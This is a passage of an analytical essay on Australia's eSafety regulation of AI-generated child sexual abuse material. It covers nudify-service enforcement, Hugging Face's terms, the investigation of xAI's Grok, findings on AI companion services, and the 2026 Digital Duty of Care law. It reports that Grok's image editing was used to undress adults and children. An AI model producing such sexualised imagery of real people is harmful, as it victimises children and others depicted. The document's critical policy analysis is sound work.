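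eSafety conceded less on scanning itself. *eSafety mandates file scanning technology, but offers flexibility* reported that the regulator "has not backed down". eSafety narrowed the duty to look for terrorist material in private storage but kept the duty to detect known CSAM there. It argued that companies would have to look only for material that experts had already verified, and could do so without intruding on privacy.

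That is a fair answer for someone's stored photographs, but under the rules, image generators must automatically detect CSAM in training data, prompts and outputs, whether or not anyone has seen it before. The rules could hardly work otherwise, since a generator's outputs are new. Detection here also seems to intrude less on privacy, because a generator has to process the prompt to produce anything.

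Some companies wanted eSafety to drop the generative AI categories and wait for broader reform, while others supported dividing responsibility along the supply chain. Several large providers and trade associations called the duties on model platforms and developers disproportionate and not feasible. eSafety had asked what compliance would cost, but they gave no estimates.

They still won considerable concessions. eSafety removed some duties on model platforms and exempted services with effective controls. For "upstream" developers, who make the underlying models, it limited duties "at this stage" while the industry developed and the government considered wider AI rules. This is hard to reconcile with Inman Grant's argument. Upstream developers choose the original training data, so on her reasoning they should carry more of the burden. Her office may have been wise to avoid clashing with another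 department's rules, but the resulting Standard was aimed mainly at consumer-facing services.

### Models already on private computers

The hardest case for her position is an open model that someone has already downloaded and runs at home. The 2023 consultation announcement, carried by Medianet, said the draft standards would address synthetic CSAM "created using open-source software". The final text covers websites and apps built on such software and the platforms that distribute the models, but not a program running on a private computer, which is not an internet service. The Standard also says that images made with a platform's models, but not stored on or accessible through the platform, are generally not part of its service.

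None of Inman Grant's three reasons for putting the burden on companies works well for models that people have downloaded. The developer no longer controls the model, and nobody reviews the prompts or adds a watermark. Downloaded copies still work even if a platform deletes its own. Australia must again rely mainly on arrests under the criminal law against creating and possessing CSAM.

She could reply that this is why safeguards must come before release, and for future models she would be right. In August 2023 she warned that harm escalates once a product without guardrails is "released into the wild". Better training data is probably the most useful protection for an open model, since it stays with every copy, though someone skilled and determined enough may still be able to change the model. But the Standard is weakest here, because it requires so little of upstream developers.

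The Standard can still be useful despite private models. In 2023, Inman Grant's immediate worry was students making sexual images of their classmates, and in 2024 it was free apps that anyone with a smartphone could use. Many of these users depend on a service run by someone else, and eSafety can influence the operator if it fears a fine or wants to keep its Australian users. Restricting a dangerous model on a popular platform should also reduce new downloads. The Standard therefore has a better chance of stopping a curious teenager than a committed offender with a private copy. No one has published a count of how much synthetic CSAM each group produces.

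Inman Grant told senators that regulation alone would not solve the problem. She wanted the government to consider new powers to prevent people from creating or hosting tools whose only purpose is abuse.

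## Enforcement and new powers, September 2025 to December 2026

eSafety's grace period for the new standards ended in June 2025, and that month it set up a taskforce to enforce them. eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), a set of notes for a Senate hearing, lists nudify services and AI models that can create CSAM as one of the taskforce's four priorities. By late January 2026 the office had seven investigations open and had issued two formal warnings under the standards. One went to a random video chat app that lacked measures to stop adults contacting children. The other went to a company that ran nudify websites.

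### The nudify cases

eSafety sent that second warning on 2 September 2025. The company was British, and two of its sites together drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. Students had used both to make fake nude images of their classmates. eSafety found a breach of the Designated Internet Services Standard because the sites lacked safeguards against creating CSAM. Inman Grant pointed out that they even advertised undressing "any girl". eSafety withheld the company's name so as not to promote it.

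A formal warning carries no fine, but in November the company withdrew its services from Australia, including a third one. eSafety said Inman Grant expected this to have "a tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren victimised. By the following May all three services were back, with a new owner and compulsory age checks.

The 2026 cases rest on different rules, the industry-drafted Age-Restricted Material Codes. Since 9 March 2026 these have required online services to keep under-18s away from pornography and other adult material. In May eSafety ordered an Argentine nudify provider, which had ignored its earlier approaches, to comply within 14 days. The provider's main service and two associated ones then blocked Australians until they could introduce age checks, according to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*. In early June eSafety issued a direction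 to another company, which promised to comply within three weeks. That brought the number of services that had withdrawn or taken steps to comply to seven, and by October eSafety counted eight.

The codes and the Standard protect different people:

| User and photograph | Standard (CSAM) | Codes (adult material) |
|---|---|---|
| A student, with a classmate's photo | Service must prevent the image | Service must keep the student out |
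| An adult, with a child's photo | Service must prevent the image | No protection |
| A student, with a teacher's photo | No protection | Service must keep the student out |
| An adult, with another adult's photo | No protection | No protection |

An age check is therefore a reasonable response to the problem in schools, where the person making the image is usually a child. It does not stop an adult who passes the check from uploading a picture of a child. The Standard still prohibits services from allowing that, but age checks are the only new safeguard eSafety specified when it described the three services that had returned.

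### Did withdrawal reduce the number of images?

eSafety's announcements include no count of images before and after the withdrawals, and its traffic figures suggest that some users simply moved. Australian visits to the Argentine service rose sharply in the six months before the May direction, according to eSafety (2026), which is roughly when the British company's sites were unavailable. By March the service was drawing nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. Suppose all of those visits came from people who would otherwise have used the British sites. The withdrawal would still have removed about 60,000 of the original 100,000 monthly visits, unless users also moved to services that eSafety wasn't watching.

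Visits are a poor measure of harm, since one visitor can make many images and another none. Complaints are a better measure, but there are very few. Between July 2025 and about the end of that year, eSafety received 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images, up from 25 a year earlier. These reports include images of adults and make up about 1.4% of all its reports of image-based abuse. Inman Grant is surely right that most victims never report, but the numbers are too small to show whether a withdrawal worked.

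The most likely effect is a partial reduction, mainly among teenagers who would use whatever site came up first. The British company withdrew only from Australia, so its sites remained a danger to children elsewhere.

### Hugging Face

eSafety warned Hugging Face, a platform where people upload and download AI models, that Australians were using some of the models it hosted to make CSAM, including images of real children and survivors of abuse. The company then changed its terms, which now require every account holder to take steps to minimise the risk that people will use an uploaded model to produce CSAM or terrorist material.

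This is roughly the minimum that the Standard requires of a model distribution platform, but it lets eSafety seek a civil penalty if Hugging Face learns that an uploader has broken the terms and fails to act.

A single model can power many nudify sites as well as programs on private computers, so removing it early from its host could prevent more harm than shutting any one of those sites. eSafety did not say how many models had been removed under the new terms, which are unlikely to deter an uploader who built a model for abuse. The change will achieve little unless Hugging Face looks for such models or acts quickly on complaints.

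### Grok

Grok, the chatbot xAI offers on the social network X, is a general-purpose product and so a harder case than a nudify service. Shortly before Christmas 2025 it gained an image-editing feature, and users soon complained that people were using it to undress adults and children in photographs. According to Cyber Daily's *eSafety commissioner suggests action to be taken against Grok* (2026), Inman Grant responded on LinkedIn that reports to her office about Grok and sexualised images had doubled since late 2025. Some of the reports involved adults, and others involved potential CSAM.

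eSafety described the same rise as "from almost none to several" over a couple of weeks. That is a much less alarming way to put it, and a more informative one. The case for investigating never depended on the number of Australian complaints, though. The IWF and others had reported that Grok may have produced CSAM, and one such image would be reason enough to ask about its safeguards.

Inman Grant repeated her 2024 warning about the burden on investigators and called for safeguards "across every stage of the product life cycle". Her office wrote to X about protections against misuse of Grok. The office was also in close contact with foreign regulators and international child protection organisations, which had noticed similar patterns.

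In January 2026 eSafety opened an investigation into whether xAI had complied with the Designated Internet Services Standard. A separate investigation of X, over the prevalence of CSAM on the platform, began in 2025. eSafety asked both companies for information and otherwise declined to comment. It appears to have announced no finding against xAI by early December 2026.

The Standard covers CSAM, so eSafety can't use it against a general failure to stop users undressing adults. eSafety itself also can't ban Grok, and it can ask the Federal Court to do so only if the company has twice broken a civil penalty provision and the service poses a significant risk to community safety.

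In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating CSAM with Grok, the first case of its kind, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the time, plaintiffs in other lawsuits were arguing that xAI was responsible. Inman Grant's position allows for the user to be guilty of a crime and the company to have failed to take precautions, so a win against the user would not settle eSafety's question about the company's precautions.

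### What companies told eSafety

In October 2025 eSafety demanded answers about CSAM and other risks from four AI companion services, which offer chatbots for friendship or romance: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. eSafety published the results in 2026:

- Two of the four did not monitor prompts or outputs across all their models for unlawful or harmful material, and a third did not check outputs across all of its models.
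- Two did not test all their models for ways to misuse them.
- Two did not report CSAM to the authorities or to a body such as NCMEC, and did not warn users that asking for it is a crime.
- Two had no dedicated safety staff or moderators.

This is better evidence of neglect than Inman Grant's earlier figure of five reporting companies out of 15,000. These companies run chatbots that people could plausibly misuse to generate CSAM, and they admitted themselves that they lacked precautions. The findings show that precautions were missing, but not how much CSAM, if any, the services produced. One company blocked Australian users after receiving its notice. Character.AI introduced age checks and removed the chat function for under-18s. This protects children from its chatbots but doesn't stop an adult from asking one for CSAM.

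The big technology companies must report to eSafety every six months. In July 2026 the office found "significant gaps" in their response to sexual extortion, in which an offender typically tricks someone into sharing intimate images and then demands money. According to Xinhua's *Social media giants failing to address rising rates of sexual extortion* (2026), some platforms had no clear way to report it and were not using software that recognises the scripts offenders follow. *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse* (Stanciuc, 2026) also emphasises the failure to use this software. This supports Inman Grant's complaint that companies don't use helpful tools that are already available, but it has little bearing on whether they can detect synthetic images.

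### Her evidence and her call for inspections

The federal parliament's inquiry into AI called Inman Grant to its hearing on 20 October 2026. The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) used her office's submission to preview her evidence. eSafety had helped introduce a reporting system in schools, where more teenage boys were making sexual deepfakes of girls from publicly available photos. The submission presented enforcement against the eight nudify services as a success.

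The submission also conceded that eSafety may be unable to have a face swap or a fake dance video removed, though it can cause deep distress, unless it meets the threshold of one of the complaints schemes. This gap affects the handling of bullying, not CSAM. The submission also warned about extremist propaganda and about abusive partners using AI to control their victims.

In November, Inman Grant called for stronger powers to examine AI systems and better technical skills for regulators. She argued that company policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work, Telecompaper reported. Her own record supports this argument, since the findings on AI companions came from the companies' answers. Under the Standard, an AI company also makes the first judgement about how risky its own product is, and one that has never tested its model may honestly believe the risk is low.

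Testing an image generator for CSAM would be awkward because a successful test creates illegal material. Regulators would need clear legal authority and strict controls, or would have to examine the company's safeguards and test records instead. The bill then before parliament partly addressed what she wanted. According to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), it dealt with investigative powers, access to data for research and "sock puppet" identities, or fake accounts. A fake account can show what a chatbot gives its users, but not what its developer trained it on.

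### The Digital Duty of Care

Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026. It creates a Digital Duty of Care, a general duty on online services to protect users from serious harm. Services must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them before people get hurt, which is close to what Inman Grant has long called Safety by Design. They must also assess their risks in writing every year, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026). The law applies to AI chatbots as well as games and apps, but exempts low-risk services, such as a café's website.

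The government needed the Greens to get the bill through the Senate. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. For a company with revenue of A$10 billion, that would be A$500 million, about ten times the A$49.5 million maximum under the Standard.

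The Greens also won Australians the right to sue a platform that breaches the duty. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes the legal academic Tina Popa, who noted that the original framework gave individuals no dedicated right to compensation. A student whose classmates used a chatbot to make fake nude images of her might now have a claim against the chatbot's maker, but she would probably find it much harder to collect from an anonymous nudify operator overseas. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate complaints body will offer a faster route than the courts.

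The duty takes effect in a year and replaces the existing codes of conduct, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The government's September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would start the duty 12 months after the governor-general's assent and repeal the codes and standards at the same time. On that timetable, the Designated Internet Services Standard stays in force until late 2027.

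The general duty replacing the Standard is broader but leaves more to each company's own assessment of risk, at least until eSafety or the government spells out what it requires. The Standard sets specific tasks for high-risk image generators, such as regular testing. If the new rules omit these detailed requirements, regulation of synthetic CSAM could become weaker.

### The new notices against nudify services

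One part of the law, already in force, lets Inman Grant order the removal or blocking of any app or website whose main purpose or use is making fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

Parliament amended the government's September draft before passing the bill. Under section 86B of that draft, the Commissioner needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone designed the app or site for the "predominant purpose" of generating fake nude material, or that people were predominantly using it for that. She could then order an app store to remove the app, or a search engine to remove links and advertising, normally within 24 hours. The draft penalty for ignoring a notice was up to 6,000 penalty units, 12 times the figure for ignoring an ordinary removal notice under the 2021 Act.

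A site that advertises itself as a nudify service easily meets the first test. If its owner relabels it as a photo editor, it may still meet the second test. For example, if 9,000 of the 10,000 images it produces each day are fake nudes, making them is clearly its predominant use.

The tests depend on the proportion of a service's images that are fake nudes, not their number. A general chatbot that made ten million images a day, 1% of them fake nudes, would produce 100,000 fake nudes a day, 11 times as many as the nudify site, but would meet neither test. Grok would therefore almost certainly fall outside this power, and eSafety would have to rely on the Standard for now and the Digital Duty of Care later. A site that hosts thousands of models for many purposes would probably fall outside it too.

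For dedicated nudify services, though, the new power closes a gap. eSafety no longer has to show that a service lacks safeguards against CSAM or lets children in. The test in the draft covered fake nudes of adults and made no exception for services with age checks, so services that returned to Australia by adding age checks could still disappear from search results.

### The free-speech objection

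The opposition Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* objected that the September draft lacked adequate safeguards for speech and journalism and gave the Communications Minister too much power. The party's leader, Angus Taylor, later called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vague definitions of harm, backed by fines of up to 5% of revenue, would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

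eSafety rejected the warning. Its answer, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*, was that internet companies make their money from engagement. They therefore have a commercial reason not to delete what people want to see. This is a sensible reply for popular posts, but weaker for the rest. A post that earns a company a fraction of a cent is not worth even a small risk of an enormous fine, and a cautious company might remove frank sex education or a survivor's account of abuse.

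Commenting on the draft, UTS (2026) found little to suggest that companies would have to consider risks to freedom of expression, which the EU's equivalent law does address. Requiring them to weigh those risks would have partly answered the opposition.

All of this is a weak argument against the law's treatment of CSAM. CSAM was already criminal in Australia, so a company that blocks it suppresses no lawful speech. The risk to lawful speech comes from mistakes, such as software flagging an innocent family photograph, and from the much wider range of lawful but harmful material that the duty also covers.
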